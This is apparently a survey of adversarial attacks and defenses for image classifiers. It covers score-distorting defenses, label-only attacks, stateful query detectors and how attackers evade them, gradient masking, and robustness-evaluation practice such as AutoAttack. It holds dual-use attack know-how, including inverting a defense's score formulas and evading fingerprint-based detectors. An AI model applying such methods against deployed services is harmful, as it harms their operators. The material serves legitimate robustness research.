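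An attacker who knows the two settings, the interval length of 6 and the split at 30 percent of it, can do better by inverting the formulas. Between 0 and 6, the lower line produces only reported margins below 1.8 and the upper line only margins above 1.8, so the attacker can tell which line produced a reported margin. A report of 0.60 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 4.0. A report of 4.53 must come from the upper line, so the true margin is (4.53 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3.9. The same method works in every other interval after subtracting its starting point. If the service returns precise probabilities, the attacker can calculate the reported margin as the logarithm of the ratio of the top two.

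None of the four rules in the table uses this. The operator could keep the settings secret and change them often, but an attacker could probably work them out from the jumps in the reported margin.

The distortion also affects ordinary customers. A picture with a true margin of 5.9 gets a reported margin of 0.03. With two classes, a probability of 99.7 percent becomes 50.8 percent, so a nearly certain prediction looks like a near tie. That weakens the argument for returning scores at all.

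### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues criticized AAA for reversing the trend of the scores without considering which direction in pixel space the attacker would infer from them. For each query, their Gradient Confusion Defense computes how every logit responds to every pixel, then searches for probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The search limits the total change to the probabilities and keeps the top class the same. They report that this adds about 15 percent to the computation.

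Tests of the defense used four score-based attacks, some in more than one norm, with up to 1,000 queries per picture. On a CIFAR-10 network, the defense cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38 to 30.71 percent under the L-infinity norm and from 87.76 to 4.15 percent under L2. On ImageNet, it cut the L-infinity attack's success rate against a ViT-B/16 network from 97.90 to 33.83 percent.

Their explanation is that the attacker keeps following a wrong direction. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the apparent gradient differed from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average. By their theorem, an error of 28 degrees makes a random search misjudge about one small step in six. The cosine of 28 degrees is 0.88, while HopSkipJump makes progress with cosines of 0.14 to 0.37. An error of that size should slow an attack without stopping it, so something else probably contributes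 to the large drop in success. The successful L-infinity attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 network needed only 11 queries on average, which suggests the search either succeeded almost at once or got stuck.

The adaptive tests were also mild. One averaged ten answers to the same query, which counters randomness, but this defense has none. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. It succeeded on 30.12 percent of pictures against ViT-B/16, compared with 33.83 percent for ordinary Square Attack on the same network, so it seems not to have found the defense's main weakness. Pendulum did raise the success rate against AAA, from 26.74 to 40.53 percent.

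The defense changes the scores more than competing defenses do. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 per image on average, about twice AAA's 0.28. Since the probabilities sum to one, about 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others.

None of the three teams reported how its defense fares against a label-only attack. Fu and colleagues say they left such attacks out because their method does not move the decision boundary, so in that setting it "neither helps nor harms defense". Javeri and colleagues focused on score-based attacks because they consider them stronger and harder to defend against. That ranking holds for undefended networks, but a defense that damages only the scores can make label-only attacks the stronger of the two.

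In CIFAR-10 tests of a defense that alters scores, the best score-based L2 attack succeeded on 4.15 percent of pictures when limited to an L2 change of 1.0 and 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, had reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries on another CIFAR-10 network, so at least half of the pictures were within that limit. If the two networks are similarly fragile, an attacker who ignored the altered scores would probably succeed more than ten times as often as one who used them.

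### How many queries withholding scores costs

Withholding scores would be a reasonable defense for many services if label-only attacks were always as slow as the earliest ones. In tests by Brendel and colleagues on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations, Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 of each, and the label-only Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions.

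That number is for running the attack until it can barely shrink the perturbation any further. An attacker who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted attack, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved it toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a dalmatian.

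Attacks published in 2026 are designed for far smaller query budgets. Their goal is usually to find an adversarial example within a fixed L-infinity limit, which is easier than finding the smallest possible perturbation, so their query counts aren't directly comparable with the 1.2 million. *GuidedRay* tests targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and reports a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks at every budget.

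Much of GuidedRay's saving in queries comes from better starting directions. A targeted attack has to find a direction in which changing the picture eventually makes the classifier assign it to the chosen class. On ImageNet, a direction taken from a photograph of the target class worked 10.12 percent of the time, compared with 0.52 percent for one taken from an unrelated photograph. GuidedRay generates varied directions from the target class and screens each with a single query.

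Liu and colleagues designed their attack for even tighter limits, sometimes fewer than 100 queries, and it computes its starting pattern without any queries. They report that it outperforms earlier label-only attacks most clearly when few queries are allowed, and that it also works on commercial services.

At Clarifai's old prices, the first 2,500 queries were free, so 500 queries would cost nothing and 5,000 would cost $6. Query fees therefore no longer protect a service from the newer attacks on the pictures where those attacks succeed. An attacker with many pictures can also spread the cost by training a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did, because each new picture then needs no more queries.

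### Watching for runs of similar queries

An operator can also look at what customers submit. Label-only attacks leave a recognizable trail because they send many nearly identical pictures, and withholding scores lengthens it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes several systems that look for this trail, and the ways around them:

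- An early detector compresses each query into a short code and checks it against earlier queries from the same account. An attacker with several accounts can get past its original version.
- Blacklight cuts each query into short stretches of pixel values and computes a fingerprint of each with a hash function, which turns the stretch into a short string. It compares the fingerprints with those of past queries from every customer, so extra accounts don't help. Attackers have evaded it with changes that alter the fingerprints while the picture stays nearly the same.
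- Boundary detection flags accounts that submit many pictures whose top two probabilities are almost equal. By the time an attacker has pictures like that, an adversarial example is usually close.

Detectors that check only for similar images also flag innocent customers as attackers, such as one whose security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames.

The 2026 paper adds a check on how the operator's own probabilities change over time. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the probabilities in an attack depend on one another. According to the paper, probabilities for camera frames should not show this kind of dependence. The operator can run the check even if customers see only labels. The paper also adds secret random values to the fingerprints, so an attacker cannot work out in advance which changes will evade them.

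In its tests the system detected every attack sequence from the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and two score-based attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 6 percent. Other leading detectors caught 97 percent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 42 percent. Even a 6 percent rate is high for a large service. If one sequence in a thousand is an attack and the 6 percent applies to whole sequences, the operator would investigate about 60 innocent customers for each attacker.

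Newer label-only attacks are harder to detect because they send fewer queries and change large blocks of pixels between them. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. The new detector's main result covers four standard attacks but not theirs, so the detector's performance against this kind of attack is unknown. A detector also needs access to the queries, so it cannot protect a model that runs on the attacker's own device.

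## How did label-only attacks become a standard check of claimed robustness?

Query fees and detectors hinder attackers who must send their images to someone else's server, but researchers testing a published defense run it on their own machines, where a million queries take only computing time. They can therefore use a label-only attack to find out whether a gradient attack failed because the network is robust or because its gradient is useless. The field's main evaluation guidelines have recommended this check since 2019 but do not require it. AutoAttack, a widely used test suite, uses a score-based attack for this purpose instead.

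### What the comparison can prove

A white-box attacker can also run any label-only attack, so a claim that a network resists white-box attacks up to some perturbation size includes label-only attacks.

If a model keeps 70 percent accuracy under a gradient attack but only 20 percent under a label-only attack with the same perturbation size, its robust accuracy is at most 20 percent, and the 70 percent figure was at least 50 points too high. Similarly, if a label-only attack needs a smaller perturbation than the gradient attack did, the gradient attack missed a closer adversarial example. DeepFool missed closer examples in this way on the adversarially trained MNIST network, with distance measured in L2.

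It proves much less when a label-only attack does worse than a gradient attack. The label-only attack has less information, so it usually does somewhat worse on a robust network, but it also does worse on a fragile one if it runs out of queries.

The table gives invented results for four networks that each classify 90 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if neither attack on it fooled the network.

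| Network | Accuracy, gradient attack | Accuracy, label-only attack | Accuracy, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 55% | 47% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 50% | 52% | 35% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 80% |

- **Network A** gives no sign of masking. The label-only attack succeeded on only 1 percent of the pictures where the gradient attack had failed.
- **Network B** has a masked gradient. Its robust accuracy is at most 18 percent, and a repaired gradient attack may push it lower.
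- **Network C** looks normal if one compares the averages, since the gradient attack did slightly better. But the label-only attack succeeded on another 15 percent of the pictures, so the gradient attack is failing on many of them.
- **Network D** has not really faced a label-only attack, because the attack fooled it on no pictures at all. The tester should run the same attack on an undefended network, and if it fails there too, the attack's settings are wrong.

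### Warning signs and gradient-free tests

Brendel and colleagues proposed using label-only attacks to check claimed robustness in the 2017 paper that introduced the Boundary Attack. They argued that defenders could easily block every other kind of attack. A non-differentiable step stops gradient attacks, randomness disturbs attacks that read scores, and training on examples from other models weakens transfer attacks. When one of these attacks fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model is robust or the test was weak. They also released the Boundary Attack in Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, so other researchers could run it without writing their own version.

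A few months later, Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of a masked gradient:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures, although it could replace each picture entirely.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. They suggested trying 100,000 or more random points.
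5. Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

They cautioned that these signs might not catch every case. Some signs also take more work to check than others. A tester can vary the number of steps or the perturbation limit in an existing gradient attack, but comparing that attack with a black-box attack requires setting up and tuning another method.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They gave a name to the gap between a model's real weakness and the weakness that a test finds:

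$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its average loss under the worst permitted perturbations and the average loss that the attack achieves. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss for an ordinary network, but the extra loss that a stronger attack achieves is a lower bound on this gap. Uesato and colleagues advised researchers to ask whether their test would find adversarial examples if there were any.

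Their main tool was SPSA, a score-based attack adapted from a 1990s method for optimizing without a gradient. Like other score-based attacks, it estimates the gradient from how the logits change when the picture is changed slightly at random. Because it measures these changes over a small distance rather than at a single point, it can work where rounding has made the true gradient zero.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
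|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradient, averaged over the random choices |
| HGD, ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Gradient through the whole system |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The permitted L-infinity perturbation was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The team needed SPSA for only two of the four defenses that failed. For HGD, they ran an ordinary gradient attack on the cleaning step and the classifier together, which HGD's developers had not done.

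The adversarially trained network behaved like network A. It was more accurate under SPSA than under the gradient attack, and only 0.2 percent of pictures withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues called this "far from conclusive", but it is the pattern a tester hopes to see.

In the closing slides of a talk on obfuscated gradients that summer, Carlini (2018) also told defenders to try gradient-free attacks. Carlini's web page *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* gathered advice from several earlier papers, and some of its wording reappeared in the 2019 guidelines.

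### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues turned this advice into a checklist. The team included two designers of the Boundary Attack, the first author of the distillation defense, and a leading developer of adversarial training, so it had experience with both attacks and defenses.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* covers label-only attacks in its list of common pitfalls, which includes the advice to "Try at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack". Defenders should then confirm that the gradient-free attacks succeed less often than the gradient-based ones, and look closely at the settings that affect success. A separate list of severe flaws, which can invalidate a claim altogether, includes advice to compare adaptive attacks with "some combination" of black-box, transfer and random-noise attacks, but it does not mention label-only attacks. A defense paper could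 therefore avoid every flaw on that list without running one.

Carlini and colleagues wanted both kinds of attack because their weaknesses differ. Attacks that read scores fail if the defense cuts its scores off at a threshold. Label-only attacks need many more queries, but "defenses can do less to accidentally prevent these attacks". They suggested four attacks to start with:

- ZOO estimates the gradient from scores and follows it, which works poorly when the loss surface is rough.
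- SPSA copes better with rough surfaces but has many settings that are hard to tune.
- NES needs fewer queries and produces larger perturbations. One version of it uses only the top label.
- The Boundary Attack is the only one of the four that always works from labels alone.

If a gradient-free attack outperforms the gradient attack, the tester should look for what the images that only the gradient-free attack succeeded on have in common, and improve the gradient attack. The check therefore mainly helps diagnose a faulty test. On network B, a tester who stopped at 18 percent would know that the original claim was wrong but might still be overstating the network's robustness.

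The guidelines also recommend scoring each picture by the attack that did best on it. Write $c(a(x))$ for 1 if the network still classifies picture $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pictures, the recommended figure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(a(x)) \quad \text{and not} \quad \min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} c(a(x))$$

For network C, the recommended formula gives 35 percent and the other gives 50 percent.

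Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically. They expected that some useless defense could satisfy every item, and they noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, did not satisfy them all.

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist in an appendix but reports no label-only attack. It lists several gradient attacks, a transfer attack, and a random search that it counts as gradient-free. Random search doesn't use the gradient, but it is extremely inefficient in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the guidelines list it separately from gradient-free attacks. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) made a more serious attempt, using SPSA to check whether the network's design had obscured its gradients. But SPSA uses the model's scores, so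 it isn't a label-only attack either.

### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nearly all new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But for many of the thirteen defenses they broke, the developers had reused an attack on an older defense without adapting it.

The k-winners-take-all defense is the clearest case of a missing black-box test. The network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs the network keeps, so the loss stays flat for a short distance and then jumps. The defense's developers meant to destroy the gradient and relied on transfer attacks to show that adversarial examples were rare.

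Tramèr and colleagues considered the lack of score-based and label-only attacks the biggest gap in that evaluation. They argued that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50 percent accuracy or less. The developers had claimed 50.0 percent for the adversarially trained version and 13.1 percent for the plain one. The new attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps and cut these figures to 0.16 and 0 percent, so the defense had undone the benefit of adversarial training. This attack used the loss rather than the labels, but Tramèr and colleagues noted that a label-only attack can match a gradient attack if it runs long enough.

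In other cases the gradient was usable but the test was too short. One defense, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4 percent on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity size of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26 percent, then using 250 steps cut it to 10 and three repetitions to 7. Tramèr and colleagues eventually brought accuracy to 0 with a gradient attack that, like the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary.

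A third defense, based on error-correcting codes, kept almost 40 percent accuracy when each pixel value could change by 0.5. A change that large can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The developers misread this warning sign and cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable steps from the calculation and strengthened the attack, and accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 fell from the reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

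Testing with a label-only attack did not always reveal that a defense was weak. ME-Net, a randomized defense, had been tested with both a score-based and a label-only attack, but "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) still included it among the thirteen defenses it broke.

### AutoAttack and the choice of scores

Libraries such as Foolbox and CleverHans made individual attacks easy to run, but a tester still had to choose among them and tune the settings. Tramèr and colleagues held that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, thought that an automatic test could at least set a minimum. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and scores each picture by whichever attack succeeds:

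1. A many-step gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls.
2. The same attack with a loss based on logits, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that reads scores, with 5,000 queries.

The logit-based loss is meant to resist the masking that distillation caused. In its basic form, it is

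$$\frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The cat photograph with logits of 5.0, 3.2 and 0.9 gives −1.8/4.1, or −0.44. If every logit grows a hundredfold, the result is −180/410, which is the same number. The attacker doesn't need to know the temperature or even that the network was distilled.

Square Attack is in the suite because it fails in different circumstances from the other three. Croce and Hein chose it because it uses no gradient, not even an estimated one, has few settings, and works across many models and datasets. They also cited its success rate and how few queries it needs. A label-only attack would have been much slower. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions per picture on ResNet-50, 240 times as many as Square Attack is allowed. In a white-box test the scores are available anyway,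 so ignoring them mostly wastes time.

This choice leaves a gap when a defense distorts its scores without changing its labels, as AAA does, because Square Attack can follow the distorted scores in the wrong direction. A tester can get around this by attacking the original logits, but has to notice the problem first. A label-only attack would not be affected.

Croce and Hein's results include real counterparts of the invented networks. The table gives their accuracy under three of the attacks and under the whole suite. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

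| Network | Cross-entropy gradient attack | Logit-based gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

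The network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 has such large logits that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient is zero. Square Attack did better than the cross-entropy attack by more than 30 points, which would have alerted anyone who had run only those two attacks to the problem. An attack with a logit-based loss then did better than Square Attack, so changing the loss was enough to fix the test.

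On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks, and FAB found no adversarial examples. The automatic suite AutoAttack still left the network with 18.5 percent accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack left 0.16 percent on their copy of the defense. AutoAttack showed that the robustness claim was false but not how weak the network was.

The MNIST row is more surprising, because adversarial training is the usual example of a defense that doesn't hide its gradients. Square Attack did better than every gradient attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, by half a point to six points. Gradient attacks with AutoAttack's settings therefore miss some adversarial examples on MNIST, even for well-trained networks.

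Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random steps, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. For 13 of the networks, accuracy was more than 10 points lower. Croce and Hein described the suite as a "minimal test for any new defense", which is fair given the suite's result on k-winners-take-all.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020, ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude randomized classifiers, classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, and classifiers that run an optimization loop for each prediction. These rules keep out many of the designs that obscure gradients, but they don't require testing a model against a label-only attack.

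### Recommended, but not required

Label-only attacks are a standard check in the sense that they are recommended. A gradient-free attack that uses scores is probably more common in practice, because AutoAttack includes one.

Reviewers have applied the recommendation loosely, as the case of Sabre, the filtering defense from 2024, shows. Carlini called the 2019 guidelines "widely accepted best practices" and listed seven ways in which Sabre's evaluation departed from them. One was the lack of any gradient-free or label-only attack. Another was that the published accuracy was higher after 100 gradient steps than after one, which is the first of the warning signs from 2018. The paper still appeared at a leading security conference.

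It is unclear how many defense papers from 2025 and 2026 include a label-only test, but researchers still publish defenses without one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks for two of the 2018 warning signs and runs a standard test suite. The developers of the two 2026 defenses that distort scores reported no label-only results, though they claimed protection only against attackers who use scores.

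Independent testing makes up for only some of these omissions. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated older defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

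## When does a label-only check mislead?

A label-only attack can mislead researchers, usually by making a fragile model look robust. If the attack succeeds, it produces an image that anyone can check by submitting it to the model. If it fails, the model may be robust, but the attack may also have run out of queries, or random answers or an irregular decision boundary may have misdirected it.

How strongly a failed label-only attack suggests that a model is robust depends on how often the same attack breaks fragile models of the same kind. If the attack always fails on robust models and breaks 98 of every 100 fragile ones, a failure is 50 times as likely on a robust model as on a fragile one, which is good evidence. If it breaks only 40 of every 100 fragile models, the ratio drops to 1.7, and a failure is very little evidence. Rounding and randomness protect fragile models from label-only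 attacks and also mask gradients, so the check tends to be weakest on the defenses where it is most needed.

### Attacks that stop too early

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both start from a picture far from the original. A picture of random noise is typically at an L2 distance of at least 16 from any CIFAR-10 picture. If the test allows a distance of 0.5, the perturbation has to shrink more than thirtyfold, and the tester records a failure if the attack stops before then.

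Brendel and colleagues plotted perturbation size against the number of queries for twelve pictures, on an axis that runs to about two million queries. The perturbation became almost imperceptible long before the attack converged, so a tester who stopped at that point would have overstated the distance to the decision boundary. The table uses invented distances for four pictures and a limit of 0.5 to show how stopping early affects robust accuracy.

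| Queries | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Accuracy at a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0% |

All four distances were still falling after 1,000 queries, so the 100 percent in the first row reflects the budget and not the network.

A short test can make a defense look strong, as a recent malware detector shows. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) defends a network that labels Windows programs as malicious or harmless from 2,381 numerical features. The defense combines randomness with rounding. It runs the network ten times with dropout on and measures how much the answers vary. If they vary a lot, it rounds the features more coarsely and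 also consults a second classifier.

| Attack | Success on the defended detector | Most queries or steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 37.2% | Not stated |
| Many-step gradient attack | 35.2% | 20 |
| Gradient attack adapted to the defense | 31.5% | 50 |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 3,000 |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi concluded that the similar results across attacks indicated "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". A robust model would produce similar results, but so would a fragile one if the label-only attack stopped too soon. With the schedule Chen and colleagues published, 3,000 queries allow about 11 rounds of HopSkipJump. According to the formula for its accuracy, the cosine between the estimated and true normal would rise only from 0.16 to 0.29 over those rounds, even with noise-free labels.

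The table of label-only and score-based results also has no row for the undefended detector. Gradient attacks fooled that detector 68 to 75 percent of the time, but without a HopSkipJump figure we can't tell whether the defense cut HopSkipJump's success rate to 18.7 percent from 70 percent or from 20 percent. The adapted attack is another reason for doubt, because it did worse than two ordinary attacks, and an attacker who knows the defense should do at least as well as one who ignores it. Different perturbation limits might explain that.

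To support the claim of robustness, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi would need to:

1. Run HopSkipJump on the undefended detector with the same limits.
2. Plot its success against the number of queries until the curve flattens.
3. Repeat the attack with the random dropout choices fixed, so that the same program always gets the same label.
4. Switch off the rounding and the second classifier in turn, to see whether either one is what stops the attack.

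The defended detector reportedly handles 11,638 programs a second on one graphics processor, so 50,000 queries per program would take only about four seconds.

### Models that answer differently each time

Randomness can defeat a gradient-free test even when the test has plenty of queries. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the training data. The front end barely changed the pictures, but it made the gradient nearly useless.

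Nothing in the front end's design explains the gradient masking. Every part is differentiable, and it has a shortcut connection of the kind that normally helps gradients pass through a network. Boytsov and colleagues also ruled out numerical errors as the cause.

They then built ensembles of three networks and had the system pick one at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

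| Model | Unaltered pictures | 50-step gradient attack | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | Not run |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks, random choice | 92% | 2% | 76% | Not run |
| Three networks with front ends, random choice | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The gradient attack fails against the front end alone, but Square Attack exposes the problem immediately. Randomness alone stops Square Attack but not the gradient attack. A model with both passes both tests. Square Attack probably fails on this combined model because the score also changes whenever a different network handles the query.

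Boytsov and colleagues also ran an expanded version of AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over the random choices, on ensembles with front ends. The best ensembles kept 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54 percent on CIFAR-100 and 63 percent on ImageNet, compared with 71.1, 42.7 and 59.6 percent for the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The ensemble figures come from at most 500 pictures and are uncertain by 5 to 9 points, so they place the ensembles near the top but don't establish a record. Under the attack that bypasses the front end, accuracy was 5, 3 and 0 percent.

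The gap was even larger when the starting classifiers had some adversarial training. One CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8 percent accuracy under the standard attacks and 18.2 percent under an adaptive one.

The front end returns almost the same picture it receives, so an attacker with the weights can simply ignore it, compute the gradient of the classifier alone and use that to change the picture. Building the adversarial examples entirely on the bare classifier and then submitting them to the full system also works.

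AutoAttack can work on randomized ensembles whose members don't have masked gradients. Boytsov and colleagues built one from three networks of different designs, without front ends. An ordinary gradient attack left it with 64 percent accuracy, but AutoAttack cut this to 29 percent, about the average for the three networks attacked separately. AutoAttack can mislead when a model combines randomness with masked gradients. Its version for randomized models contains only gradient attacks, and its warning that a model is random is easy to miss.

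The study did not include a label-only attack, but random answers should disrupt one too. Suppose an attacker moves a cat photograph toward a misclassified picture, and the three networks change their labels at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the label depends on which network answers. A binary search for the boundary ends somewhere in this range, and the labels for probes around that point depend on both the direction of the probe and the network that answers.

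The tester also has to decide what counts as success. At a distance of 0.25, one of the model's answers in three is wrong. If the tester submits the finished picture once, the model passes as robust two times out of three. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one wrong label.

One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke is an extreme case. Its classifier compares a picture with a generative model of each class, using ten random samples per class by default. When they submitted the same unaltered picture several times, the classifier got it wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time. At 5 percent, an attacker who submits the original picture 100 times has a 99.4 percent chance of getting at least one wrong label. Drawing more samples fixes this but makes every classification slower.

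A network can also be random by accident. Boytsov and colleagues point out that if a researcher leaves a network in training mode in the PyTorch library, dropout stays on and the network behaves much like a randomized ensemble.

### Boundaries broken into fragments

A classifier can always give the same label for the same input and still have a boundary too irregular to measure with short probes. The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to produce such a boundary. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) started from evidence that accurate networks may always have adversarial examples, and aimed to make those examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

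Suppose a layer of Xiao and colleagues' network produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, keeps the two largest and sets the others to zero. The next layer multiplies the first three by 1, 0.8 and -0.7 and adds the results to get the cat logit, which is 3.00 + 1.61 = 4.61. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output from 2.00 to 2.02, the layer keeps the third instead of the second, and the logit drops to 3.00 - 1.41 = 1.59. Between such jumps the network is linear, so its gradient is exact, but only within a very small region. Xiao and colleagues proved that wider layers make these regions smaller, at least for a layer with random weights.

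The researchers knew that black-box attacks often do better than white-box ones on a model with a masked gradient, and reported that this did not happen with their network. Without adversarial training, the network kept 13.1 percent accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 62.6 percent under a transfer attack. But the transfer attack came from a network of a different design, which made it weak, so the warning sign did not appear.

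When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the logits along a random direction and saw them jump repeatedly as the input changed by only 0.1 percent. They suspected that these jumps could create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confident and correct. The attack that worked averaged over random perturbations with a typical size of 8/255 per value, which smooths out the jumps.

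HopSkipJump's default probes are too short to reliably find the direction of the larger region of wrong labels. Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations about 5,000 times larger than HopSkipJump's probes at an L2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 picture. The probes would probably measure the edge of one fragment, which may not point toward the larger region. A tester can lengthen them, but has to suspect the problem first. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels by a large amount, which may be why it did better on this defense than AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

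How well a label-only attack would do is less clear than the general argument suggests. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if run until they converge. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that Tramèr and colleagues only hypothesized that querying the network would work well against k-winners-take-all, and ran no experiment. Their successful attack needed the loss and, in the published formula, its gradient.

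### Passing the checklist is not proof

The absence of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018 doesn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cited eight papers as examples of a trend toward treating the absence of all five as proof that a defense does not rely on masking, then looked for a counterexample.

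Popovic and colleagues chose parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise, then ran a ten-step gradient attack both in its ordinary form and with gradients averaged over the noise. The table gives the results for noise in the weights, with one noise level per layer.

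| Network and test | L-infinity limit | Accuracy without noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to add almost 10 points of accuracy in the second row, but under the averaged attack the network was 6 points less accurate than one without noise. All the other variants of the defense also lost their advantage under the averaged ten-step attack.

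The signs detect a gradient that fails outright better than one that is only noisy. With noise in the ResNet-50 at 4/255, accuracy was 71.2 percent after a single gradient step and 60.6 percent after ten, so the longer attack was stronger, as expected when gradients are reliable. A label-only attack might not have revealed the problem either, because the same noise makes labels inconsistent near the decision boundary.

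Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report of the checklist and did not repeat it on their own networks, so the pass and the failure come from different training runs. The result still shows that the published checks were not enough for this defense. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but warned that even this might not catch every case.

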